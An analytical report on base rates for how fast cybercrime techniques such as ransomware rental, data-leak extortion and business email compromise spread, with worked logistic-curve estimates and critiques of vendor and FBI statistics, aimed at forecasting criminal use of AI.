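# Base rates for sudden adoption of new attack techniques and what they imply for forecasting AI misuse

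## What counts as sudden adoption, and how it is measured

An attack technique is a repeatable way of carrying out one part of a cybercrime, such as hiding a link in a QR code or threatening to leak stolen data. Some techniques spread among criminals within months, others took a decade, and many never caught on. This history can help forecasters estimate how likely criminal use of AI is to go from rare to dominant within a given time.

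A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. The reference class is the group of cases that the forecaster accepts as comparable. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, and the owner learns that builders finished 5 of 20 similar kitchens in that time. The base rate is 25%, a sensible starting point before the owner considers this builder's particular merits. If the owner narrows the reference class to kitchens in old houses, the base rate might drop to 1 in 8.

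Choosing a reference class is harder for attack techniques, because people remember the ones that spread. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, a study of innovation in cybercrime, Collier and Clayton (2022) observe that criminals never use most truly novel attacks at any scale. One of their examples is Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by reading it very rapidly. They place Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in common encryption software that was trivial to exploit, at the other extreme. Attackers can use flaws of that kind to reach very large numbers of systems within hours. A reference class of famous techniques includes Heartbleed but leaves out Rowhammer, so it overstates the chance that the next technique will spread.

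### Shares and the logistic curve

The basic measure of adoption is a technique's share, the fraction of attacks in a stated set (the denominator) that use it. If users report 1,000 phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in a month and 50 contain a QR code, the share is 5% of user-reported phishing emails. The share of all phishing emails sent could be quite different.

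Takeoff is the point at which a technique's share of attacks first passes 5% and keeps rising. The 5% threshold is a convention, chosen because a few misclassified attacks can double a smaller share. A technique is dominant when its share exceeds 50%. Its ceiling is the highest share it reaches before it levels off or falls. A technique can grow quickly and still never become dominant if its ceiling is below 50%.

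Adoption often traces an S: slow at first, steepest halfway up, flat near the ceiling. Growth needs people who already use the technique, from whom others can learn it, and people who have yet to take it up. Early on the first group is small, and late on the second is. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share at time t, L is the ceiling, t0 is the moment when the share reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

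ln(s / (L − s)) = k(t − t0)

The left side rises in a straight line with slope k, so two observations are enough to find k. It equals the change in the logarithm between the two observations divided by the time between them. When L is 100%, the logarithm is the log-odds of the share, ln(s/(1 − s)), and k is the log-odds slope.

If a technique's share rises from 5% in month 0 to 20% in month 6, and the assumed ceiling is 100%, its log-odds rise from −2.94 to −1.39. That is an increase of 1.56 in six months, so k is about 0.26 per month.

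A more intuitive measure is the 10–90 time, the time a technique takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Over that period the logarithm rises from ln(1/9), or −2.20, to ln(9), or +2.20. The total rise is 2 ln(9) ≈ 4.39, so at a slope of k per month it takes 4.39/k months. With k at 0.26, that is about 17 months.

All of this rests on the assumed ceiling, which nobody knows early on. The same two observations fit very different futures:

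| Assumed ceiling | k per month | 10–90 time | Share passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.26 | 16.9 months | month 11 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 15.5 months | month 14 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 9.5 months | never |

A technique with a lower adoption ceiling appears to spread faster but matters less in the end. Forecasting whether a technique will become dominant therefore requires separate estimates of its speed, its ceiling, and the chance that it takes off at all.

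The spread of attack techniques can be compared with that of ordinary technologies. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same curve to national adoption records for 112 technologies. The median k was 0.16 per year, which corresponds to a 10–90 time of 27.5 years. Newer technologies spread faster, with a median of 7.2 years for the most recent, which came to market in 2011. Small, cheap and simple technologies also spread faster than large and complex ones, which is a reason to expect attack techniques that need only an email account and a template to spread quickly.

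The comparison is limited because, as Greene and colleagues note, public adoption data favour technologies that succeeded. They also discarded any curve with k above 1 per year as possibly implausible. The invented technique above has a k of about 3.1 per year, so they would have excluded it. Their data can show that cybercrime moves quickly by ordinary standards, but not how unusual a 17-month rise is.

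A discontinuity is a jump much larger than the technique's own earlier trend predicts, so fast growth alone does not qualify. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. In the worked example in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a 95-year discontinuity. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that clearly jumped ahead by more than a century on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less clear-cut ones. These counts are not a base rate, because the researchers searched specifically for abrupt cases.

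The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. If a technique's share rises from 2% to 4% in one year and to 14% the next, the second year's 10-point rise equals five years of progress on a linear trend, which is a four-year discontinuity. On a log-odds scale, the earlier trend already predicts about 8%, and the discontinuity is only about eleven months. Early logistic growth always looks like a break from a straight line, so the log-odds scale is safer for judging whether adoption jumped.

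### Counts, shares and losses

Many published figures report growth in the number of attacks or in money lost, rather than shares. Neither kind of growth can be converted directly into a measure of adoption.

Suppose a technique appears in 20 of 100,000 attacks one year and in 300 of 100,000 the next. The count has grown fifteenfold, a 1,400% increase, while the share has risen from 0.02% to 0.3%. Another fifteenfold increase the following year would bring it to 4,500 attacks, or 4.5%, which is still below takeoff. The share can also change when the count doesn't. If 10,000 attacks a year use a technique and the total falls from 100,000 to 50,000, its share doubles without any new criminals adopting it.

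A technique's share of losses can also differ from its share of attacks, because a few attacks with large losses can outweigh many with small ones. If 1,000 attacks using one technique cost victims $100,000 each and 99,000 other attacks cost $100 each, that technique accounts for 1% of attacks and 91% of losses.

The 1,400% figure has a real counterpart in data on 2025 scams that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, published in January 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, impersonation scams grew 1,400% in volume over the year, while related payments rose by more than 600%. Neither growth rate measures what fraction of crypto scams involved impersonation. The category is also not clearly bounded, since Chainalysis found that romance and investment scams now often include some impersonation.

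### How the figures go wrong

Even a properly stated share can change for reasons unrelated to criminals, such as a new definition. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual analysis that pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, shows that the share of breaches that began with stolen or guessed credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Verizon had just added a category for pretexting, in which the attacker invents a situation to deceive the victim. Without the new category, the share would have been 16%, so relabelling accounted for three of the nine points. If credential abuse is counted at any stage of a breach rather than only the first, the share is 39%.

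A security company sees attacks on its own customers, so the date on which a technique became dominant can depend on whose data an analyst uses. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. It reviewed 24 reports from 22 vendors and compared ten datasets covering 2019 to mid-2023. Direct attacks send traffic straight to the target, while reflected attacks bounce it off third-party servers that amplify it. Two vendor reports showed a rise in reflected attacks and three showed a fall. In data from the network-security company Netscout, direct attacks overtook reflected ones for the last time in the second quarter of 2021. In data from Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, direct attacks had the larger share throughout.

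Filters can change a technique's measured share even when criminals use it as much as before. Imagine that criminals send 1,000 emails using technique A and 1,000 using technique B. The filter stops 990 of the first and 500 of the second. Technique B then makes up 98% of what reaches users, although criminals use the two equally. When the filter learns to stop 990 of B as well, B's share of delivered mail falls to 50%, and it looks as though criminals have begun to abandon it. Breach data pass through several such filters. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue points out that an attack enters the dataset only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, and a report reached a contributor. Ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) featured in 48% of breaches, but that figure does not directly measure an organisation's chance of suffering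 a ransomware attack.

Counts for recent periods tend to be too low at first because investigators keep finding old cases. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reports that Chainalysis first put the 2024 scam total at $9.9 billion, later raised it, and expected its 2025 total to rise in the same way. Comparing a revised total for one year with an initial total for the next will therefore underestimate growth.

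Publishers' own interests can also shape the figures. Hiesgen and colleagues, who include staff of Netscout and Akamai, found that even the most detailed vendor reports did not explain clearly how the vendors identified attacks. Some vendors chose numbers that made the threat look worse. Vendors also switched between absolute and relative figures to suit their message, and a 500% rise could stand for a small absolute change.

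Collier and Clayton describe how many groups besides vendors benefit when attacks seem sophisticated. Criminals want to look skilled. A breached organization seems less negligent if its attacker was brilliant, and its IT department can ask for a bigger budget. A responder at IBM told Axios for *The myth of the sophisticated hacker* (2019), "No one is going to say they were breached by average hackers." Police can use an attacker's apparent skill to explain a failure to catch anyone, or to make an arrest more impressive.

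One of their cases is the 2015 breach of the British internet provider TalkTalk. The attackers were teenagers using SQL injection, a way of slipping database commands into a website's input. The technique was older than they were, but TalkTalk described the attackers as very smart and their methods as ever more sophisticated. The regulator fined the company £400,000 for lacking basic protections.

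Changes in how labels are applied can look like sudden adoption. Collier and Clayton report that the proportion of frauds US courts classed as sophisticated rose from 2.9% to 11.7% between 2005 and 2013. The legal research they draw on attributes the rise to judges applying the label more freely, with little change in the frauds. Security companies add to the effect when they coin a name for each minor variation, such as "quishing" for phishing with QR codes, because a technique is counted only once it has a name.

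Their argument is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, because they offer cases and incentives but don't count how often the word "sophisticated" was wrong. They also accept that some attacks are sophisticated. Their view that the technical basis of cybercrime had changed little in a decade dates from June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't settle whether AI is an exception. The incentives still apply, since a company that lost data to "an AI attack" has the same excuse TalkTalk used.

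### AI-written, AI-assisted and AI-run attacks

"AI attack" is a poor category because AI's share of the work varies widely. In an AI-written attack, a model produces the text, image or voice. In an AI-assisted attack, people use AI for some tasks but direct the operation themselves. In an AI-run attack, an AI system chooses and carries out most steps with little human direction. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) makes finer distinctions, using six levels based on the scale for self-driving cars. At level 2, the AI helps to plan and a human executes the plan. Level 5, at which the AI handles every task without human intervention, was still an aspiration in mid-2025.

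These kinds of attack can overlap, and each needs its own denominator. Suppose 10 out of 100 criminal gangs write their phishing emails with AI, and those 10 send nine-tenths of all phishing emails. AI-written messages would then dominate phishing emails, even though only a tenth of gangs use AI and perhaps none of them lets it run an operation. A single curve for "AI crime" would average these measures together and hide the differences between them.

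Investigators can examine a suspicious email for signs of machine writing, but an attacker's requests for coding help leave traces mainly with the AI provider. Verizon found that the median threat actor had researched or used AI assistance in 15 documented techniques. That figure shows how many techniques an attacker may use AI for, but not what share of attackers use AI, so it can't be plotted on an adoption curve.

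The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates observed crime trends from confirmed uses of AI. It reports a 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 as a trend, and lists the evidence of criminals using deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of people) separately. Coverage of the Chainalysis figures was less careful. PYMNTS named impersonation and AI tools as two drivers of the increase in scams. TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025* (2026) described the 1,400% increase as growth in "AI-powered impersonation tactics". *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, went further and presented the surge as a result of scammers' AI tools. But the impersonation category includes a phishing campaign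 that posed as the American road-toll service E-ZPass. A forecaster who treated the 1,400% as a measure of AI adoption would count all of those fake toll notices, whether or not the scammers used AI to produce them.

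## Ransomware, its rental model and the threat to leak stolen data

The rise of ransomware involved three adoptions, which happened at very different speeds. Criminals made little use of the malware itself for 24 years after it first appeared. Ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers rent their malware to other criminals (affiliates) for a cut of the ransom, took about three years to go from the first reports to wide use. The threat to publish stolen data went from almost no ransomware cases to most of them in about a year.

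### From the AIDS trojan to CryptoLocker

Joseph Popp, an American biologist, distributed the first known ransomware in December 1989 by mailing about 20,000 floppy disks labelled as information about AIDS. After the victim started the computer about 90 times, the program hid folders, scrambled file names and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama.

Popp's scheme worked poorly as a business. The key that scrambled the file names could also unscramble them, and every disk contained a copy, so researchers soon gave away a repair program. Popp had to buy and mail a disk for each new victim. Collecting the money required an address that investigators could watch, and police arrested Popp within months.

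Other people solved these problems one at a time. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed that malware could carry a public key, which locks files but cannot unlock them, while the attacker keeps the matching private key. Email and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) later made it almost free to reach another victim. The payment problem took longest to solve. Investigators can trace a bank transfer to a named account holder. Prepaid vouchers, a common method around 2012, were harder to trace, but each held only a few hundred dollars and gangs had to resell them at a discount.

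CryptoLocker combined public-key encryption, delivery by botnet, and payment in vouchers or Bitcoin. It spread from September 2013 until an international police operation broke up its network in mid-2014. Bitcoin removed the limit on the size of a ransom and worked across borders, and no bank could block or reverse a payment. A gang could also give each victim a separate Bitcoin address and see at once who had paid. The group behind Locky, one of the largest strains of 2016 and 2017, did this.

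Bitcoin's ledger is public, so researchers can count ransoms too. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), by Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, covers 13,497 ransom payments worth $101 million, made to 7,321 addresses collected from earlier research and public reports. The median payment was $1,176, small enough to pay with a few vouchers. The largest, from the meat processor JBS in June 2021, was about $11 million.

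Cryptocurrency was probably the last thing ransomware needed to catch on, though the evidence is mostly timing. But Bitcoin had existed since 2009, CryptoLocker's victims could still pay by voucher, and botnets had improved over the same years. We can measure how long ransomware took to catch on, but not how quickly its use grew, because we have no record of its share of attacks between 1989 and 2013.

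### Renting out the malware

In early operations, the person who wrote the ransomware usually also spread it and demanded the same fixed price from every victim. Oosthoek and colleagues call this commodity ransomware. Under the rental model, developers maintain the malware and often run a payment site with a chat service for negotiations, while affiliates break into networks. Criminals who can't write encryption software can therefore still run attacks, and dozens of intruders can use one good program.

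*A Tale of Two Markets* dates the first reports of ransomware rental to 2016, although a free kit called Tox, whose author kept a fifth of each ransom, had appeared a year earlier. GandCrab, a service that opened in January 2018, did much to establish the rental model, which became widespread in 2019. Its operators closed it in mid-2019, claiming $2 billion in ransoms, a figure nobody has confirmed. By then Sodinokibi, also known as REvil, had appeared with code similar to GandCrab's, and it became the leading rental brand.

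Rental operations soon collected nearly all the ransom money. Oosthoek and colleagues classed 16 of the 87 criminal groups they studied as rental operations. Those 16 received 64% of the payments and about 95% of the money ($95.7 million). They received roughly $11,000 per payment on average, compared with $1,150 for the commodity groups.

The sample is uneven because the researchers had unusually complete records for one rental group, NetWalker, which accounts for $26.7 million, and because the JBS payment alone makes up a tenth of the total. Without these two, rental groups still received $58 million of the remaining $63.5 million, or 91%, so they don't explain the result. Missing payments are a bigger problem, because many victims don't report them. A shopkeeper who paid $500 has little reason to file a report, so commodity ransomware is probably undercounted.

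Case counts give a lower figure. The best come from Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. In Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Up 33% As Maze and Sodinokibi Proliferate in Q1 2020*, Sodinokibi accounted for 26.7% of cases and two other rented strains, Phobos and Dharma, for 7.8% each. Rented strains therefore made up at least 42% of cases, since this total leaves out smaller rental brands. Measuring how quickly that share changed would require a comparable figure from 2016 or 2018.

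Researchers who watched darknet markets and forums for two years reported in 2020 that ransomware rental offers were few compared with other illegal digital goods, and that many were of doubtful authenticity. They judged the threat modest relative to its reputation. Their findings are compatible with the payment data. Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Fall as Fewer Companies Pay Data Exfiltration Extortion Demands* distinguishes open services such as Dharma, which advertise on forums and charge nothing to join, from closed ones such as Sodinokibi and Conti, which vet their affiliates. The closed groups tend to attack larger companies, and a count of public advertisements will largely miss these groups and much of the ransom money.

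The profits explain why affiliates kept joining. Coveware's *Ransomware attackers down shift to ‘Mid-Game’ hunting in Q3 2021* (2021) put the cost of an attack at $2,500 and the revenue at $140,000. It also reported fewer than 20 arrests worldwide, compared with roughly 25,000 serious attacks in 2020. The revenue figure is close to the average ransom among victims who paid, so it overstates what a typical attack earned, but even if only one victim in ten had paid, attacks would have earned several times their cost.

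### The threat to leak stolen data

In November 2019 the group behind a strain called Maze began to copy victims' files before encrypting them, and to publish the files of those who refused to pay. According to Coveware's *Ransomware Demands continue to rise as Data Exfiltration becomes common*, it was the first ransomware group to run a public leak site. A strain called Chimera had already threatened German victims with publication in 2015, but there was no sign that its operators had copied any files.

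Coveware's quarterly reports followed the tactic from its first months until growth levelled off. As Coveware's *Ransomware Costs Double in Q4 as Ryuk, Sodinokibi Proliferate* (2020) explains, its staff and other response firms on its platform record the same data for every case. But the measure changed along the way:

| Quarter | Cases with confirmed data theft | Cases with a threat to leak data |
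|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | "virtually non-existent" | |
| Q1 2020 | 8.7% | |
| Q2 2020 | 22% | 30% |
| Q3 2020 | | almost 50% |
| Q4 2020 | | 70% |
| Q1 2021 | | 77% |
| Q3 2021 | | 83.3% |

Coveware's *Ransomware Attacks Fracture Between Enterprise and Ransomware-as-a-Service*, which covers the second quarter of 2020, is the only report that gives both measures. The eight-point gap between them consists of cases where attackers threatened to leak data but no theft was confirmed, and some of those threats were bluffs. By the end of the year, Coveware was seeing gangs fabricate evidence of thefts that never happened.

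According to the next quarter's report, cases with stolen data had doubled. That fits a rise from 22% to almost 50%, but the first figure is the share of cases in which data was stolen, and the second is the share with a threat to leak it. The share with such a threat grew by about two-thirds.

A consistent slope therefore has to start at 30%. Coveware's *Ransomware Attack Vectors Shift as New Software Vulnerability Exploits Abound* gives the end point, 77% in the first quarter of 2021. The log-odds rise from −0.85 to +1.21 in three quarters, so k is about 0.69 per quarter. The 10–90 time is 4.39/k, which is 6.4 quarters, or about 19 months.

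Starting from the 8.7% figure instead gives a k of 0.89 per quarter and a rise from 10% to 90% in about 15 months. Ending that mixed series at 70% shortens the rise to about 12 months.

Some of the extra speed is real. Confirmed theft rose from 8.7% to 22% in one quarter, a larger increase in log-odds than the threat measure showed in any later quarter. Keeping that early growth and removing only the jump from 22% to 30% gives a k of 0.79 and a 10–90 time of about 17 months. This assumes that threats and thefts grew at the same rate in early 2020.

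The assumed ceiling matters about as much. With a ceiling of 100%, the 19-month curve predicts that 93% of cases would involve a leak threat by the third quarter of 2021, ten points more than Coveware found. With a ceiling of 85%, the curve predicts 84%, almost exactly right, and the 10–90 time falls to 14 months. But a forecaster in early 2021 had no way of knowing that 85% was the better choice.

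By any of these calculations, the technique took off around the start of 2020 and became dominant in Coveware's cases before the end of the year. There was no discontinuity after takeoff, since the log-odds rose by similar amounts, 0.81 and then 0.89, in the two quarters after the threat series began. There may have been a discontinuity at the start, but its size is unknown because "virtually non-existent" isn't a number.

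Coveware's clients are also an unusual group. Its *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) describes its data as "observed casework, not a representative market sample", and the leak threat probably affected which victims became clients. In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, half include a leak threat, and half the firms in each group have good backups. Of the 50 firms that face only encryption, the 25 with backups restore their files and never call a negotiator. The other 25 call, as do all 50 firms that face a leak threat. The leak threat is therefore present in 67% of the negotiator's 75 cases, compared with 50% of all the attacks.

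In this example the observed log-odds are too high by 0.69, which is about one quarter's growth. A constant bias of that size would make the technique look dominant about three months early but would not change the slope, so the estimate of how fast the threat spread is more reliable than the estimate of how common it was.

### Why rivals copied Maze so quickly

Other gangs could imitate Maze with very little effort. Intruders who are ready to encrypt a network can usually reach its file servers, and copying some files first takes little extra skill. Coveware found that they generally took whatever was on the most convenient server. The files were rarely worth selling to anyone else, because the gangs took them only to pressure the victim.

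Gangs also did not need a new way to break into networks. Most affiliates bought access from specialists, and in early 2020 a login to a company's remote desktop system cost as little as $20, according to Coveware. Gangs could now use the same login both to lock a company's files and to steal data they could threaten to leak.

The benefit was large because backups, the standard defence, did not protect against the new threat. A company with good backups could previously restore its files and ignore the gang. Once the gang had stolen data, the company often had to make contact, if only to find out what had been taken. Coveware calls the theft a "conversion tactic", a sales term for turning more prospects into paying customers. In its cases from the third quarter of 2020, 74.8% of companies threatened with a leak paid.

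Market concentration also helped data theft spread. Three strains accounted for 54% of Coveware's cases in the first quarter of 2020, so a few developers could change how a large part of the market operated. Attackers regularly stole data with seven strains by the end of that quarter, and with over a dozen in the next. Adoption within each strain was gradual, however. Sodinokibi was one of the seven and made up 26.7% of all cases, but only 8.7% of all cases involved theft, so at most a third of Sodinokibi attacks can have involved it.

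Affiliates then took the practice of leaking stolen data with them from one ransomware brand to another. When Maze's operators wound it down in the autumn of 2020, many affiliates moved to a new strain, Egregor. Maze and Sodinokibi had each taken about six months to publish data from their first 50 victims. NetWalker took three months, Conti six weeks and Egregor three weeks. Coveware considered Egregor's pace artificially high, but the shortening times still suggest that later adopters didn't have to learn the practice from scratch.

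This single case shows that several favourable conditions were sufficient together, but not which of them mattered most, because they were all present at once. It also shows that the four years between Chimera's empty threat to leak data and Maze's real one had little to do with technical difficulty.

### Ransomware since 2021

The leak threat remained common after it became less effective. The share of threatened companies that paid fell from 74.8% in the third quarter of 2020 to 59.6% in the fourth. Victims had learned that gangs often kept the data or demanded a second payment. Police confirmed this on a large scale in February 2024, when they took over the servers of LockBit, a major rental service. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete.

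Some gangs dropped encryption and relied on the leak threat alone. In early 2021 the group CL0P exploited flaws in Accellion's file-transfer software, which gave it access to data but no way to spread ransomware. It extorted tens of millions of dollars from dozens of victims, although most refused to pay. Later similar campaigns earned less per victim. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that about 2.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 organisations affected by CL0P's attack on another product, MOVEit, paid. Coveware recorded no payments after CL0P's 2024 attack on Cleo's software.

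In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware saw data theft in 76% of its cases, but only 15% of victims who faced theft without encryption paid. A few very large ransoms still make theft alone worthwhile for attackers. That quarter the Silent Ransom group targeted American law firms, in some cases by sending people posing as IT staff into their offices. The ransoms it collected helped push Coveware's average payment to $1.88 million, compared with a median of $150,000.

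Not all ransomware attackers use the rental model either. "Lone wolf" attackers, Coveware's term for individuals or small groups outside the affiliate system, were the largest category in the same quarter, at 17% of cases.

It isn't clear whether encryption is in decline. Coveware reports that fewer of its cases reached encryption. But Sophos, which observes different victims, surveyed organisations for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) and found that 56% of attacks succeeded in encrypting data, a higher rate than in 2025.

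Ransomware's share of all data breaches has grown much more slowly than the leak threat did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* (2025) reports that Verizon found ransomware in 32% of breaches in its 2024 edition and 44% in its 2025 edition. Verizon's 2026 figure is 48%. The log-odds rose by 0.67 over those two years, so k is about 0.34 per year, and going from 10% to 90% would take 13 years at that rate. The leak threat's k was about 2.7 per year, eight times as high.

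Even the slower rise may be partly due to definitions. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) counts ransomware "with or without encryption", so it includes gangs that only steal data. Verizon also defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data, so an attack that encrypts files qualifies only if it also copies them. When gangs took up data theft, more of their attacks would have qualified as breaches, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

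Payments have been roughly flat. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million in 2025 and expects the figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Its first count for 2024 was $813 million, which it later revised to $892 million. The 8% decline in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* comes from comparing the first count for 2025 with the revised count for 2024, while comparing the two first counts gives a 1% rise. The 2025 total is somewhat below those of 2020 and 2021.

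The share of victims who pay has fallen on every available measure. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis rates of 78.9% in 2022 and 63.8% in 2024, and The Record gives 28% for 2025. In Coveware's cases, the rate fell from 77% in 2019 to 20% in 2025. Verizon's latest figure is 31%.

This decline makes the most widely quoted measure of ransomware activity, the number of victims named on leak sites, harder to interpret. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 new names on more than 70 sites in the first quarter of 2026, against 977 two years earlier. But gangs mainly list victims who refuse to pay. If they attack 100 companies and 60 pay, 40 names appear. If they attack 100 again the next year and only 30 pay, 70 names appear, a 75% increase from the same number of attacks.

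## Business email compromise

Business email compromise (BEC) is a fraud in which a criminal poses by email as an executive, supplier or other trusted person and gets someone to send money to the wrong account. It spread much more slowly than the tactic of threatening to leak stolen data. Complaints about BEC grew for at least five years before levelling off and never came close to a majority of reported cybercrime, though losses from BEC are among the largest of any type.

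### Invoices, bosses and gift cards

In the altered-invoice version, the criminal poses as a supplier and writes to the customer asking for payment into a new account. The customer is expecting a bill, and the amount looks normal. According to *Internet Crime Complaint Center's (IC3) Scam Alerts* (FBI, 2014), businesses typically discovered the fraud when the real supplier asked to be paid for goods it had delivered.

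Executive impersonation, or "CEO fraud", relies on authority. A criminal posing as the chief executive or finance director emails an employee with an order to wire money at once. By 2015 some criminals were posing as the company's lawyers and demanding secrecy, often making contact just before the banks closed.

The gift-card version brings in much less per victim. The supposed boss asks an employee to buy gift cards and send the codes, which the criminal can spend or resell without a bank account.

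The criminal can either imitate an email address by changing a character or two, or break into the real mailbox. A hacked mailbox also shows who approves payments and when executives will be travelling. The FBI announcement *Business E-mail Compromise* (January 2015) noted that fraudulent requests had coincided with executives' trips.

### Complaints and losses since 2014

Victims report these frauds to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received its first BEC complaints in 2010 and began tracking them in October 2013. The earliest full-year count is in the FBI's *2014 Internet Crime Report*, and the figures for the next two years are in the 2015 and 2016 editions. The Washington Times (2018), Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Releases 2018 Internet Crime Report* (2019) and Fortune (2020) reported the FBI's figures for 2017, 2018 and 2019, respectively. The last three rows are from the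 FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Complaints | Change | Reported losses | Change | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,417 | | $226m | | $94,000 |
| 2015 | 7,838 | +224% | $263m | +16% | $34,000 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | +53% | $360m | +37% | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | +31% | $675m | +88% | $43,000 |
| 2018 | over 20,000 | +27% | $1.2bn | +78% | $60,000 |
| 2019 | about 23,000 | +15% | $1.7bn | +42% | $73,000 |
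| 2023 | 21,489 | −8% since 2019 | $2.95bn | +73% since 2019 | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | 0% | $2.77bn | −6% | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | +16% | $3.05bn | +10% | $123,000 |

From 2016, the counts include a related fraud against individuals' email accounts, which drew only 281 complaints in 2015. The 2015 report gives two loss figures for BEC, $263 million in its text and $246 million in its table. With the lower figure, that year's growth in losses would fall to 9%.

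Growth in complaints slowed every year and had stopped by the early 2020s. Losses kept rising because the average loss nearly doubled between 2019 and 2023. The totals don't show whether criminals chose richer targets or asked for more, or whether victims with small losses didn't report them.

BEC made up 0.9% of all IC3 complaints in 2014, 2.7% in 2015, 4.0% in 2016 and about 5% in 2019, which met the 5% threshold for takeoff. By 2025 its share had fallen to 2.5%, as other complaints grew faster.

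Between 2014 and 2019 the log-odds of that share rose by 1.76, so k was about 0.35 per year and the 10–90 time about 12.5 years. That assumes a ceiling of 100%, which is clearly too high. With a ceiling of 6%, the 10–90 time is about 6.6 years. Even in the fastest year, 2014 to 2015, the log-odds rose by only 1.13, compared with about 2.7 per year for the leak threat. Adoption was not sudden by any of these measures, although there is no earlier trend against which to test 2015 for a discontinuity.

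The answer changes if we measure by money lost. In 2019, BEC accounted for $1.7 billion of the $3.5 billion in losses reported to the IC3, or 49%, just short of dominant. By 2025 its share had fallen to 15%. BEC losses had grown by about four-fifths, but other losses had grown faster, and investment fraud alone cost victims $8.6 billion that year.

### The FBI's warnings of 2015 and 2016

The FBI's public announcements were much more dramatic. In August 2015, the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2015) reported a 270% increase in victims and losses since January. The Washington Times (2015) called this a "surge since January" in crimes.

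The 270% increase is consistent with a comparison of two running totals that both start in October 2013. The January announcement reported 2,126 victims and $215 million in losses over 14 months, and the August one reported 8,179 victims and $799 million. A running total rises even when the pace of crime is constant. At the 14-month average of 152 victims a month, the victim count would have grown by 64% in the next nine months.

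The annual reports also show complaints accelerating in 2015, but they show losses rising only 16%, compared with 272% in the running totals. One reason for the gap is that the August total was for "exposed" losses, which include money that criminals tried to take but didn't get.

In an April 2016 alert, the FBI's Phoenix office repeated the old 270% figure alongside a new total of 17,642 victims, according to Business Insurance's *FBI warns of growing losses from business email scams*. The new total is more than eight times January's figure.

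Two months later, the FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise* reported that exposed losses had risen 1,300% since January 2015. Its $3.1 billion total now included reports to foreign police and banks. Complaints to the IC3 alone came to $1.05 billion, 390% above the January 2015 total. About two-thirds of the new total therefore came from sources that the January 2015 figure had apparently left out.

By the end of 2016 the rise had reached 2,370%, according to CIO Dive. In the annual series, losses were 59% higher in 2016 than in 2014.

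Some of the jump in complaints in 2015 probably came from publicity. The January announcement described the fraud in full and asked victims to label their complaints "BEC". The IC3 had estimated in its 2014 report that fewer than 10% of fraud victims filed with it directly. If the share of BEC victims who filed had risen from 5% to 15%, complaints would have tripled even if the number of crimes had stayed the same.

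The fall in the average loss from $94,000 to $34,000 would be expected if either victims with smaller losses had started to report or criminals had turned to smaller firms. If the true number of frauds grew only as fast as total losses, by 16%, there would have been about 2,800 complaints in 2015 without better reporting, which would then account for some 5,000 of the 5,400 additional complaints. That assumption is extreme, but the figures don't rule it out.

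The new category by itself seems to have had less effect. The IC3 added it to its crime-type table in June 2014, and the table shows 1,495 BEC complaints for the rest of the year, or 214 a month. Subtracting those from the year's total of 2,417 leaves 922 for January to May, or 184 a month. The monthly average for 2015, after the announcement, was 653. The comparison is rough because the table includes only $60 million of the $226 million in BEC losses for 2014, so the FBI may have compiled the two counts differently.

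The FBI's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* attributes part of the doubling in exposed losses between May 2018 and July 2019 to greater awareness. But awareness is a weaker explanation for the annual growth after 2016. Complaints roughly doubled between 2016 and 2019 while losses rose almost fivefold, so the additional complaints were not mainly about small sums.

### What set the pace

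BEC needs very little technical skill, because a criminal can send a plausible request from a free email account without malware or a network intrusion. Many of the early offenders also had experience with fraud. In its 2014 alert, the FBI described the scam as apparently Nigerian-based and traced names, phone numbers and bank accounts in the complaints to older Nigerian frauds.

Finding targets was not the main limit either. The Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, reported that 80% of businesses received at least one such email in 2018.

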